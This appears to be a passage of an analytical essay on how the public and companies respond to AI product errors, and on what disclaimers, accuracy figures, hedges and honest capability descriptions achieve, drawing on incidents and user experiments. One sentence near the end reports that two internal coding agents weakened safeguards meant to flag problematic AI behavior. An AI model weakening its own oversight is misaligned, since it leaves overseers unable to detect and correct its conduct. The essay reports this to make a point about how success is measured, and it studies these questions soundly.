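Apple withdrew its notification summaries only where a mistake appeared under a well-known publisher's name. It continued to summarize notifications from other apps, in italics and with a warning about errors. This comparison is more informative than most comparisons between companies because the developer and the feature were the same. The partial withdrawal fits the idea that authority lowers tolerance, but another explanation is that a false headline can mislead many people and is easy for journalists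 to check, while a garbled summary of a friend's message affects one person, who can open the original.

The news summaries came back in July 2025 in a test version of iOS 26. Users had to turn them on, and saw a red warning that summaries might change a headline's meaning, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 beta 4 re-enables Apple Intelligence notification summaries for news apps*. AppleInsider observed that news and entertainment was the only category with such a warning. The summaries were also labeled "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", which moved responsibility for the wording from the publisher to Apple. Apple said it had improved the summaries too, according to Tom's Guide's *Apple Intelligence will summarize news again in iOS 26*, so a calmer reception would not show that the new label was responsible.

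### Fast exits for modest products

Google withdrew Gemma from AI Studio faster than any other product in the table was withdrawn, although the company had promised ordinary users nothing. Gemma is a family of models that developers can download and build into their own software. AI Studio is a website where users had to state that they were developers.

Senator Marsha Blackburn found that when Google's Gemma model was asked whether she had been accused of rape, it invented an accusation and linked to news articles that did not exist. She published a letter to Google's chief executive on 31 October 2025, and within hours Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, according to *Google removes Gemma models from AI Studio after GOP senator’s complaint* (Whitwam, 2025).

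In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, Google said that non-developers had been asking Gemma factual questions and that it "never intended this to be a consumer tool or model". Blackburn rejected this defense. She pointed out that Google's consumer chatbot, Gemini, did not invent accusations when asked the same question (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire*, 2025). She concluded that Google knew how to prevent the problem and had released Gemma without the safeguards. She also complained that removing Gemma from one website had not contained it, because developers could still use it.

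A modest description therefore didn't make Blackburn more tolerant of Gemma's errors, though probably no description would have. Google may also have been worried about legal risk. Outlook Business' *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* mentioned that Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, was already suing Google over similar false claims.

Two withdrawals in 2026 also involved products with no claim to expertise, and false information was not the main complaint about either. On 7 July, Meta launched Muse Image with a feature that let users make AI pictures of other people by typing in the usernames of public Instagram accounts. Meta dropped the feature within four days, after a Hollywood union and others objected on privacy grounds, according to The Straits Times' *Meta scraps AI image feature amid privacy backlash* (2026). Meta said it had intended to offer a useful creative tool and give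 people control over their public content, as quoted in Danish in Vallentin's *Efter bred kritik* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Amazon Pulls AI Toys After 'Chucky-Like' Accidents Expose Disturbing Dangers* (2026) reported that Amazon removed AI chatbot toys for children in December after tests found disturbing content and dangerous advice.

Quick withdrawals of AI features have become fairly common. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that an AI feature in Google Earth lasted a single day in the summer of 2026. Companies that release features quickly may partly be using public anger as a test, in which case a withdrawal harms them less than it appears to.

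### Products that stayed up

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared talking to the model with talking to a PhD-level expert on any subject. Within days, people were sharing screenshots in which it miscounted the b's in "blueberry" and produced maps of the United States with invented state names.

GPT-5 had been presented as an expert, but it made simple, public mistakes. People mocked it, but OpenAI did not withdraw it. The company did bring back an older model, GPT-4o, after users protested its removal. Many of them had liked GPT-4o's warmer manner.

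Google has called its AI search summaries "helpful" and "reliable" (Gregory, 2026, *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*). In early January 2026, *The Guardian* reported that one summary told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat food. According to TechSpot, experts said this was the opposite of the right advice and could increase the risk of death. Other summaries gave misleading figures for liver tests, which might have led people with serious liver disease to think they were well.

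Google then removed the summaries for two searches, on the normal ranges for liver blood tests and liver function tests. Gizmodo tried both searches and confirmed the removal in *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026). Slightly different wording could still bring up a summary, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most*. Google declined to comment on individual removals but said it acted when summaries lacked context. It had claimed far more for these summaries than for Gemma, and they could cause physical harm, yet it withdrew only a tiny part of the product.

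General chatbots have also kept giving risky answers. Before the 2026 US midterm elections, researchers put voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, such as a wrong deadline. Claude was wrong about a third of the time and ChatGPT about a tenth, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarized an NPR report. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings, and the products stayed available.

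The auditors' figures for New York's chatbot imply that between 7% and 15% of its answers were wrong, similar to the average for these seven. The comparison is rough because the two studies defined errors differently, but it suggests that accuracy alone does not explain why the city's chatbot was withdrawn and the others were not.

OpenAI has not withdrawn ChatGPT despite claims of grave injury. On 22 July 2026, Scott Winters, a former pastor from Florida, sued the company, alleging that ChatGPT had dismissed his symptoms and persuaded him to delay treatment for about six weeks, until a massive blood clot in his lungs nearly killed him. He asked the court to stop the company's health service until independent auditors had found it safe. The next day, OpenAI launched a feature that connects ChatGPT to users' medical records, and said that hundreds of doctors had helped to build it. The company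 denied Winters's allegations, and a spokesperson said that ChatGPT was not a doctor and should never replace medical care, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026).

In October, the parents of a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy also sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT gave their daughter dangerous advice on reducing her medication and encouraged her to hide the plan from her doctors. She died in February, and the amount of the drug in her blood was about a fifth of the lowest effective level, according to the Chinese magazine *New Weekly* (2026). No court has yet decided either case.

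### How an error becomes a scandal

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people judge an accident partly by what it seems to reveal about future accidents, which he called its signal value. A train crash can kill many people without causing much public alarm, because people think they understand trains. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant killed nobody at the time, but it led to stricter regulation and more opposition to nuclear power. Many people took it as a sign that the experts did not have the technology under control.

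Tessa's calorie advice had a high signal value because it suggested that a charity was about to replace trained people with software that nobody had checked, and that other callers in distress would get similar answers. Apple's false headline suggested that any alert on the phone might be false. A promise of authority should raise an error's signal value, because people learn more from a mistake they didn't expect, as Maria did from the machine's.

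Slovic's theory also predicts that people will react less to an error as it becomes familiar. That may partly explain why wrong voting information from seven well-known products caused so little trouble in 2026, while the Instagram feature and the children's toys, which threatened people in newer ways, were quickly withdrawn. But the theory is easy to fit to events after the fact. Signal value would explain more if researchers asked people how alarming various errors would be before anyone knew which ones would cause a scandal.

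Someone also has to recognize the error. Maxwell said that Tessa's advice "might sound benign to the general listener", and it took her experience to see the danger. Specialists who test a product in their own field find such errors quickly, as they did with Galactica. The physician Céline Gounder put 37 questions about vaccines, autism and other topics to the chatbot on the US government's website America.gov. She reported both right and wrong answers in *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions*. Specialists are more likely to test a product this way when it is presented as an expert than when it is presented as a toy.

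Errors also spread more easily when they fit in a screenshot. Readers can see that "Netanyahu arrested" is false, and a headline such as Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)* needs no explanation. A wrong range for a liver test spreads less easily because most people need an expert to explain the mistake. How easily an error spreads therefore has little to do with how dangerous it is. The miscounted letters in "blueberry", for example, were easy to share but harmless.

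Finally, a mistake is harder to ignore when it threatens the reputation of an institution or a powerful person. The BBC and Blackburn both had reputations to defend and could put pressure on a company.

The US government launched the America.gov chatbot on 29 September 2026, billed as "super intelligent", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump 'Super Intelligent' AI Tool Stated Biden Won the 2020 Election* (2026). At first, it contradicted President Trump by correctly saying that Joe Biden had won in 2020. The Straits Times' *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that it soon stopped answering some political questions, though it still contradicted other claims of Trump's. Some people suspected that the administration had intervened. If they were right, the government restricted the chatbot for giving accurate but embarrassing answers, and a count of withdrawals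 would wrongly treat this as low tolerance of error.

### Does claimed authority predict withdrawal?

The next table classifies ten products by three features that might predict withdrawal. It leaves out America.gov because its disputed answers were true. "Removable" means the owner could drop the product or feature without damaging a larger one. Several classifications are debatable. ChatGPT's medical answers are one example, because OpenAI advertises doctors' help but denies that the product is a doctor.

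| Product | Claimed authority | Could cause physical harm | Removable | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tessa | High | Yes | Yes | Withdrawn |
| MyCity chatbot | High | No | Yes | Withdrawn late |
| Google's liver test summaries | High | Yes | Yes | Withdrawn for two searches |
| GPT-5 | High | No | No | Kept |
| ChatGPT's medical answers | Mixed | Yes | No | Kept |
| Apple's news summaries | Low | No | Yes | Withdrawn, then returned |
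| Gemma in AI Studio | Low | No | Yes | Withdrawn |
| Meta's Instagram image feature | Low | No | Yes | Withdrawn |
| AI toys on Amazon | Low | Yes | Yes | Withdrawn |
| Chatbots' voting answers | Low | No | No | Kept |

Owners withdrew three of the four products with high claimed authority and four of the five with low claimed authority, so authority made no visible difference. The severity of possible harm also made little difference, as owners withdrew three of the four products that could cause physical harm and four of the other six.

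Legal exposure is also a poor guide to which products were withdrawn. Starbuck's lawsuit may have encouraged Google to act quickly on Gemma, but OpenAI kept ChatGPT online while facing lawsuits over a death and a near-death. No lawsuit appears in the accounts of why NEDA, Apple or New York City withdrew their products.

Owners withdrew all seven products that were easy to remove and kept the three that were not. If they had kept three of the ten at random, the chance of keeping exactly those three would have been 1 in 120. That figure overstates the evidence, because the ten products are not a random sample and it is tempting to call a product easy to remove once its owner has removed it. A fairer test would use something measured before the decision to keep or withdraw the product, such as its share of the company's revenue.

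The ease of withdrawing a product also can't explain the timing. New York could have closed its chatbot as easily in March 2024 as in February 2026, but only the mayor in office at the later date had something to gain from closing it. Owners seem to withdraw a product only when they can do without it and have a reason to prefer the embarrassment of withdrawing it to that of keeping it.

A more basic problem is that all ten products made the news, which can be misleading. Suppose companies launch 200 AI products that claim authority and 800 that don't, and all of them make similar mistakes. Experts look harder at those that claim authority, so errors cause a scandal for 30% of them and 5% of the others. After a scandal, the owner withdraws the product half the time, whether or not it claimed authority.

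| | Claims authority | Claims none |
|---|---|---|
| Products launched | 200 | 800 |
| Scandals | 60 | 40 |
| Withdrawals | 30 | 20 |
| Withdrawals per scandal | 50% | 50% |
| Withdrawals per product launched | 15% | 2.5% |

A researcher who studied only the 50 withdrawals would find that 60% of the products had claimed authority, and might conclude that the public punishes such claims. Data on all 100 scandals would show no effect. Records of every launch would show that claiming authority made withdrawal six times as likely, but only because it attracted attention. None of these analyses would measure how people react to a mistake they have noticed.

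The ten real products resemble the list of scandals, but a modest product usually makes the news only if it does something else badly wrong, such as making up a crime by a senator or endangering children. The modest products among the ten therefore probably had worse failings than most modest products, which would hide any extra penalty for claiming authority. The equal withdrawal rates are only weak evidence that no such penalty exists.

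To measure the penalty for presenting an AI product as an authority, researchers would need to list new products at launch and record how their owners describe them before anyone reports an error. They could then give every product the same test questions, publish the mistakes in the same way and follow the products for a year. They should record partial withdrawals separately from full ones, since otherwise Google's removal of two searches and the end of New York's chatbot would count as the same event.

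## What disclaimers and expressions of doubt achieve

An organization that wants to keep an error-prone AI product can warn people about its mistakes, as New York City did on its chatbot's page and Apple did when it brought back its news summaries. Warnings about AI come in three kinds. A standing notice is always on display with the same wording. A statement of accuracy gives the share of answers that were right in some test. An expression of doubt applies to a single answer, as when a chatbot begins a reply with "I'm not sure, but".

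| | Standing notice | Stated accuracy | Doubt about one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | "This chatbot can make mistakes" | "Right 90% of the time" | "I'm not sure, but it seems…" |
| What people should expect | Some errors | About one error in ten answers | A likely error in this answer |
| What they should check | Anything important | Everything, if one error in ten is too many | This answer first |
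| Whom they might blame | The user who didn't check | The company, if the true rate is worse | The user who ignored the doubt |

Most experiments on these warnings measured trust or expectations, and a few measured whether people checked the AI's output. None of the experiments described below measured blame, so the last row of the table is based only on argument.

### Standing notices

The usual disclaimer seems to achieve very little. *Always Check Important Information!* reports three experiments on how people judge scientific information written by AI. A basic disclaimer had no more effect than having no disclaimer. More detailed disclaimers raised credibility ratings, even when they described AI's limitations rather than its strengths.

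Some readers may take a warning as a sign of honesty. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, describes a respondent who became more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits. Todkar, a high-school student in California, showed 52 people short texts on finance, health and AI, some with a disclaimer and some without, and asked how much the disclaimer had influenced them. The average was 3.40 out of 5 for a disclaimer in bold type and 3.12 for texts with no disclaimer, so people apparently reported being influenced by a warning that wasn't there. The disclaimer's position made no reliable difference. The study is too small to show that warnings raise trust, but it gives good reason not to measure a warning's effect by asking people how well it worked on them.

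A notice is especially weak beside an authoritative name. Someone who reads "medical expert" at the top of a page and "can make mistakes" at the bottom has to decide how much weight to give each. The name describes this specific product, but similar notices appear on many others, including some that have served the reader well. The answer is also usually confident and detailed, which gives the reader another reason to trust it. Galactica's four disclaimers had to counter all of these influences.

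Repetition is another problem. Todkar suggests that people stop noticing familiar warnings, which is plausible, but the study did not test it. Even people who read a notice attentively every time have nothing further to learn from it after the first time. If it appears under every answer, then

P(wrong | notice) = P(wrong)

and seeing it gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another. An experiment by Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, happens to contain a clear example. They wrote a correct and an incorrect chatbot answer about the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The incorrect one gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the correct amount. Both ended by advising the reader to consult a healthcare professional.

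A notice may still help if people see it before they first use a system. Maria, who believed that a sound machine is wrong only once in a hundred answers, would have lost less faith after one error if someone had corrected that belief first. Crolic's team found a similar effect when they told angry customers not to expect too much of a chatbot. But they gave that warning just before the chat began, and it was new to the customers.

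### The decline of medical disclaimers

Chatbots can also write disclaimers into their answers, but they now do this much less often on medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou put 500 common patient questions, three times each, to models released between 2022 and 2025 (*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, 2025). They counted a disclaimer only if the model said it was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3% for models released in 2022 to 12.4% for 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025.

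The baseline comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which included disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers on mental health but only 0.3% of those on drug safety and interactions. The woman who asked about warfarin and ibuprofen would almost certainly not have seen a disclaimer even in 2022.

Sharma and colleagues report a similar fall for questions about medical images, from 19.6% to 1.05%, but the second figure doesn't fit their other results. The rates they give for the four 2025 models average about 10%, because Gemini 2.0 Flash still added a disclaimer to 69% of chest X-rays and about a quarter of the other images. The researchers did not count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so the decline doesn't show that models stopped giving it. They also used the models through a programming interface, so their figures exclude any notice an app shows around the chat.

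One recommendation is to include a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapt it to the seriousness of the case. If the experiments on notices that are always shown are right, including a disclaimer in every answer would change little. Adapting the disclaimer is a better idea, because a warning that appeared only when the danger was high could show people which answers to take to a doctor.

### Stated accuracy

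People respond to a stated accuracy figure, at least until they have seen the system at work. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,994 participants. Each participant read about 40 speed dates and guessed whether one of the two people would want to meet the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their guess. Some participants were told that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time in earlier tests, and others got no figure, but everyone saw the same predictions. Halfway through, they learned that the model had been right on 80% of the cases so far.

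The model's stated accuracy affected how often people switched to its prediction and how much they said they trusted it. This effect shrank after they saw that the model was right 80% of the time. In another experiment, the model was right only 55% of the time, and once people knew this, its stated accuracy made almost no difference.

Yin and colleagues also looked at how each person's trust in the model changed. Trust tended to rise if the model had beaten the person's own score, except when it had fallen well short of its stated accuracy. That exception looks like contrast. It suggests that a company can lose trust by advertising too high an accuracy figure, even when its system is better than the people using it, though the researchers had not planned this analysis.

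All the figures in the experiment were true. The team had built four models that scored 60%, 70%, 90% and 95% on 500 other speed daters but made identical predictions about the 40 cases that participants saw. An accurate test result can therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will perform for a particular user.

Later work also suggests that accuracy matters, but not that explaining it is enough. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that a model's stated and observed accuracy generally had more influence on whether people followed it than the confidence it displayed for each prediction. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's accuracy. People understood the accuracy better but did not necessarily rely on the system more sensibly.

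A company can also describe when its system fails. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 people in Britain and a program that looks for skin cancer in photographs. Some participants got only basic information, while others also saw examples of confident or uncertain predictions. One group also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the result even though the skin was the same. Everyone then rated the program on 15 cases.

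Learning about this weakness did not reliably change overall trust in the program once the researchers had adjusted for differences between the groups. It shifted people's ratings of individual cases compared with the group that had only basic information, but not consistently. Whether the examples were encouraging or discouraging made no difference.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than what they had read. The set of cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in the individual predictions and the program's real performance, and the information added about 3%. But the program performed better on some sets than on others, so part of the 31% comes from how they calculated the gap. For the raw trust ratings, the figures were close, at 6.4% and 5.4%.

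Trust did not become more accurate over the 15 cases either, which is not very surprising because participants never learned which predictions were right. The speed-dating participants could revise their trust because a screen showed them the score. Like the skin-cancer group, people who use a chatbot for advice usually don't learn which answers were right, so a stated figure may keep influencing them long after they start using the system.

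### Why doubt has to be calibrated

Calibrated doubt about particular answers can help a user identify which ones are wrong, which a notice or an accuracy figure cannot do. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, 16 of them wrong, and the user has time to check 20. The user starts with the answers the chatbot is least sure of, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error.

| What the chatbot displays | Errors among the 20 answers checked | Errors left |
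|---|---|---|
| The same notice under all 100 answers | About 3 | About 13 |
| "84% sure" under all 100 | About 3 | About 13 |
| "95% sure" under 80 and "40% sure" under 20, both accurate | 12 | 4 |
| The same two labels, placed at random | About 3 | About 13 |
| "40% sure" under the 20 riskiest topics for the company, where it is nearly always right | 1 | 15 |

With accurate labels, the user catches 12 errors instead of three for the same effort. Random labels are worse than a notice because, although the user still catches three errors, the labels mislead anyone who believes them. Such a user expects four errors among the 80 answers marked "95% sure", when there are 13. A chatbot that labels every answer "84% sure" is perfectly calibrated but no more useful than one with a notice, because the labels don't show which answers to check.

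*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that chatbots of the time seldom expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted them to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. The researchers also confirmed that human raters are biased against hedged text. Newer models decline to answer more readily, as OpenAI's SimpleQA figures showed, but this doesn't tell users how uncertain the models' other answers are.

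### "I'm not sure, but…"

The most detailed test of doubt expressed in ordinary language is *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024). The researchers gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers from an "AI system A". The team had adapted these answers from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of them were wrong. For one group, half of the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, the phrase was impersonal, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems". Participants could also consult any other source.

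| What participants saw | Correct on questions the AI got right | Correct on questions the AI got wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% | 74.2% |
| AI answers without doubt | 88.5% | 33.0% | 63.9% |
| AI answers, half with impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 40.1% | 67.9% |
| AI answers, half with first-person doubt | 90.2% | 47.8% | 72.8% |

Wrong answers from the AI halved people's accuracy, but when the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people recovered nearly half of that loss. Overall, people were reliably more accurate with first-person doubt than with plain AI answers, while the smaller gain from impersonal doubt could have been due to chance. People without AI still did slightly better than any other group, but the AI in this study was wrong half the time, and few real systems are wrong that often.

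The researchers placed the expressions of doubt at random in this experiment, so the doubt did not indicate which answers were more likely to be wrong. It probably helped because the AI performed so poorly that almost any reason for caution was useful. When the AI was wrong but expressed no doubt, people in the first-person group answered 43.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 33.0% in the group that never saw any doubt. They seem to have become warier of the AI in general.

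Expressing doubt at random would be less useful with a more accurate AI. In the impersonal group, people were correct more often with a hedged answer than a plain one when the AI was wrong (48.0% against 32.8%), but less often when it was right (83.1% against 94.8%). If they reacted the same way to an AI that was right nine times in ten, they would make about nine fewer correct decisions per hundred with hedged answers than with plain ones.

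The hedges restored only a little of the checking that the AI had displaced. People without AI said they had used their own internet search for 93% of the questions. This fell to 19% with plain AI answers and 27% with first-person doubt, and the difference between those two figures could have been chance. Within the first-person group, though, people searched reliably more often when the AI hedged (34%) than when it didn't (23%). Participants clicked on the AI's links about a third of the time, but they claimed about twice as often that they had based their answer on reading the linked sources. One explained that it was enough for a link's title to agree with the AI.

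First-person doubt, the wording that helped most, also made people less keen to use the system. Their intention to use it averaged 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.36 for impersonal doubt and 3.25 when the system expressed no doubt. One participant found the AI too "non-committal" to trust. Most people who saw hedges thought the AI could not find a good answer, but a few suspected it was trying to avoid responsibility.

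Microsoft now includes first-person expressions of doubt, such as "I am 60% confident that…", in its design guidance. It also warns that attempts to reduce reliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with their own users.

### Confidence labels

The larger, more recent experiment by Warren and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen and Meta found weaker effects. They showed each of 5,151 American chatbot users one screenshot of a question and answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the labetalol dose. The answer was right or wrong, and some versions indicated high or low confidence with, for example, a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence about whether sources agreed.

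People rated the accuracy of answers labelled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and those labelled low-confidence at 3.62. Even low-confidence answers seemed more accurate than not. People also barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, rating them 3.78 and 3.63, so the labels affected their ratings about as much as correctness did.

The researchers then revealed whether the answer was correct. Among people who had seen a confidence sign, trust rose by 0.45 points if the answer was right and fell by 1.42 if it was wrong. The kind of label they had seen, if any, no longer made a measurable difference to their trust.

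Trust fell slightly more on average after high confidence than after low confidence (0.57 points against 0.41). Warren and colleagues suggest that people judge a confident error more harshly because it breaks an expectation. But high confidence had also raised ratings at the start, so trust had further to fall, and the larger drop doesn't show that people ended up with a lower opinion. The same caution applies to the oversold chatbots in Morabito's experiment.

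In interviews beforehand, people had expected to react much more strongly. One said that a wrong answer marked as highly confident would make them "very mad" and that they would probably not use AI again.

The eight interviewees also disagreed about what confidence meant. Some thought "85%" was the chance that the answer was right, and others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was right or matched its source. One took high confidence to mean that the AI had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". Even a perfectly calibrated label would mislead that person, because 15 in every 100 answers labelled "85%" would still be wrong. Several wanted an explanation of where the number came from, and one suggested highlighting the doubtful parts of an answer instead of giving the whole answer a single score.

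### Who should do the checking

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025), in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, object to disclaimers even if people read them. They quote the one under ChatGPT, "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info", and argue that it shifts the work of checking answers onto users. Meanwhile, OpenAI has designed ChatGPT to answer in a confident and persuasive tone, which makes users less likely to do that work.

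The objection is stronger when many people ask the same question. If 10,000 people ask for the usual starting dose of labetalol and each spends three minutes checking the answer, they spend 500 hours on something the company could have checked once. Most would not check anyway. In a survey of 1,000 American chatbot users by Warren and colleagues, 39 said they never verified answers and only 14 said they always did.

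However, users are sometimes best placed to check an AI system's answers. If a customer hasn't told a pharmacy's chatbot that she takes warfarin, only she can notice that its advice on ibuprofen doesn't suit her. Users also know which answers they intend to act on. Some have the training and the duty to check, as Maitra and colleagues accept of lawyers who cite invented cases in court.

It seems fair, then, to ask users to check what depends on their own circumstances or profession, but not the general facts they came to the chatbot to learn. A notice that tells users to check "important info" covers both. Under the path model of blame, such a notice may oblige users to check without making them any more able to do so.

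Companies may have little to gain from a warning that actually makes people look for errors. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports a study in which people reviewed the output of a program that finds objects in pictures. Those who corrected its mistakes by hand thought it less accurate, and trusted it less, than those who only marked its answers right or wrong, although the program performed equally well for both groups.

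## What an honest description of a system's abilities contains

A disclaimer has to compete with the expectations that the rest of a product creates, so it makes more sense to get the description right in the first place. For this purpose, a description is honest if readers come to expect about as many errors as the system makes, and to expect them where it makes them. Avoiding false statements is not enough, because a company can create false expectations using only true figures.

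In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* reported how well the company's coding agents, programs that write and run code to complete tasks in many steps, do its own researchers' work. The agents were much better at some tasks than at others. OpenAI estimated that they succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, the long computations in which a model learns. The estimate was 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Both figures cover 1 August to 18 October.

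### Why one label misleads in both directions

If a company sold these agents as an "AI research engineer", a customer who saw them handle a training run well might also trust them with serving code, as one might with a human engineer. Another customer who had seen their serving code might not trust them with a training run. The label would have encouraged the first customer to expect too much of the agents and the second to expect too little.

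Replacing the label with a single success rate doesn't help. If a team gives the agents 100 monitoring tasks and 100 serving-code tasks, the agents should complete 79 of the first and 25 of the second, or 52% overall. That is far below the true rate for monitoring and about twice the true rate for serving code.

Whether this matters depends on the consequences of a failure. Suppose each success saves a team two hours, while a failure sets one team back an hour and another team three hours.

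| Average hours gained per task | Failure costs 1 hour | Failure costs 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs (79%) | 1.37 | 0.95 |
| Writing serving code (25%) | −0.25 | −1.75 |
| What "52%" suggests for both | 0.56 | −0.40 |

Both teams should hand over the monitoring and keep the serving code. But if they know only the average, the first team hands over everything and loses 15 minutes on each serving task. The second hands over nothing and misses out on saving almost an hour on each monitoring task.

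The average also depends on the mix of tasks. The same agents would average 68% with four monitoring tasks for every serving task, and 36% with the opposite mix. OpenAI reports that agents' success rate on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. It warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents, so the rise doesn't show how much the agents themselves improved.

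### Tasks, success rates and how they were measured

A description of a system's abilities should list the tasks it covers in terms users would recognize and give a success rate for each. "Summarizing a hospital patient's notes for the next shift" is more useful than a broad label like "healthcare" because a nurse could check it.

Workado advertised its detector of AI-written text without that kind of detail. The company claimed more than 98% accuracy across all types of text from AI programs, according to the Federal Register (2025). The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in its complaint that independent testing found only 53% accuracy on general-purpose text, and that the model behind the detector had been trained to classify only academic writing. A blog editor who believed the advertisement would have expected fewer than two wrong verdicts in every 100, but the test result implies 47.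 Even if the detector were 98% accurate on academic papers, that would not have helped the editor check blog posts.

Listing the tasks a system can do costs a developer money, because each task needs its own test. It may also reduce sales, since a customer who wants help with something that isn't on the list will go elsewhere.

A success rate also needs an explanation of what counted as success and which cases were left out. According to The Rundown AI, the success charts in an earlier OpenAI report, from September, excluded uncertain outcomes. Suppose that 60 of 100 tasks clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 20 are uncertain. Leaving out the uncertain tasks gives a success rate of 75%, but the rate for all 100 could be anything from 60% to 80%, depending on how the uncertain ones turned out. The same report found that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had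 needed human intervention, so whether help is allowed can change the figure even more.

Journalists can easily lose these details. The summary of Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, says that the agents "fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks". But OpenAI's 25% counted only successes without human intervention, so the other 75% may include tasks that an agent finished with a little help. The headline's "ace" is too generous, since the agents needed help or failed in about one monitoring task out of five.

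Naming the test does not fully describe the method. OpenAI reported in its post on why models hallucinate that o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong. OpenAI gave 20% and 79% for the same model on the same test in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a report on how the company tested them. The difference is small, but a competitor that scored 22% could truthfully claim to be better or worse than o4-mini, depending on which figure it quoted.

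### Errors

A success rate doesn't tell a user what happens the rest of the time. On PersonQA, a test of facts about people, the system card gives these results for o3 and its predecessor, o1:

| | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47% | 59% |
| Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% |

OpenAI could have truthfully announced that o3 was more accurate than o1, and a critic could have truthfully replied that it hallucinated twice as often. If both rates are shares of all the questions, o1 gave no clear answer to about 37% of them and o3 to only 8%. That fits OpenAI's explanation that o3 made more claims, and so got more right and more wrong. Users need both rates in the table to choose between the models, because someone looking for ideas might prefer o3, while someone who planned to act on the answers without checking them would be safer with o1.

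Users also need to know what the errors look like. In a document about using GPT-5 for science, OpenAI warned that the model could invent plausible citations, mechanisms and proofs and miss subtleties in specialist fields. That warning is more useful than saying that AI can make mistakes, because a chemist who reads it knows to check the references. A rate for each kind of error would make it more useful still. The document also described its success stories as "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample".

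An honest description lists the worst errors separately, because a disaster and a typing mistake each count as one failure in a success rate. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, EconoTimes reported. An agent could do that and still complete its assigned task, which a simple success rate might count as a success.

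Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff, claimed that its rate of "critical" hallucinations was below 0.001% and its rate of "severe" ones below 1 in 100,000, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. The two limits are equal, so a hospital would have had to look for definitions to learn how "critical" differed from "severe". It would also have needed to know what the company was counting. Pieces said it had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. One error per 100,000 summaries would mean about 54 errors, but if the rate applied to individual statements and each summary contained 20, it would mean about 1,080.

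Testing such a claim would take an enormous amount of work. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n summaries is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, a team that finds no errors at all needs

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, or roughly n ≥ 3/p

To support a claim that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contain a critical error, a company would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no critical errors. At three minutes each, this would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years for one full-time employee. A company that can't afford this can still honestly say that it checked 3,000 summaries and found no such errors, which supports a rate below about 1 in 1,000.

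### Who checks and who answers

Different errors need different kinds of checking, so a description should say who has to check what. Bad serving code can be reviewed before anyone uses it. But if a monitoring agent misses a fault in a training run, it raises no alarm, so there may be nothing to review. OpenAI's 79% doesn't show how many of the other tasks ended in missed faults and how many in false alarms. A customer has to know this to decide whether someone still needs to watch the run at night.

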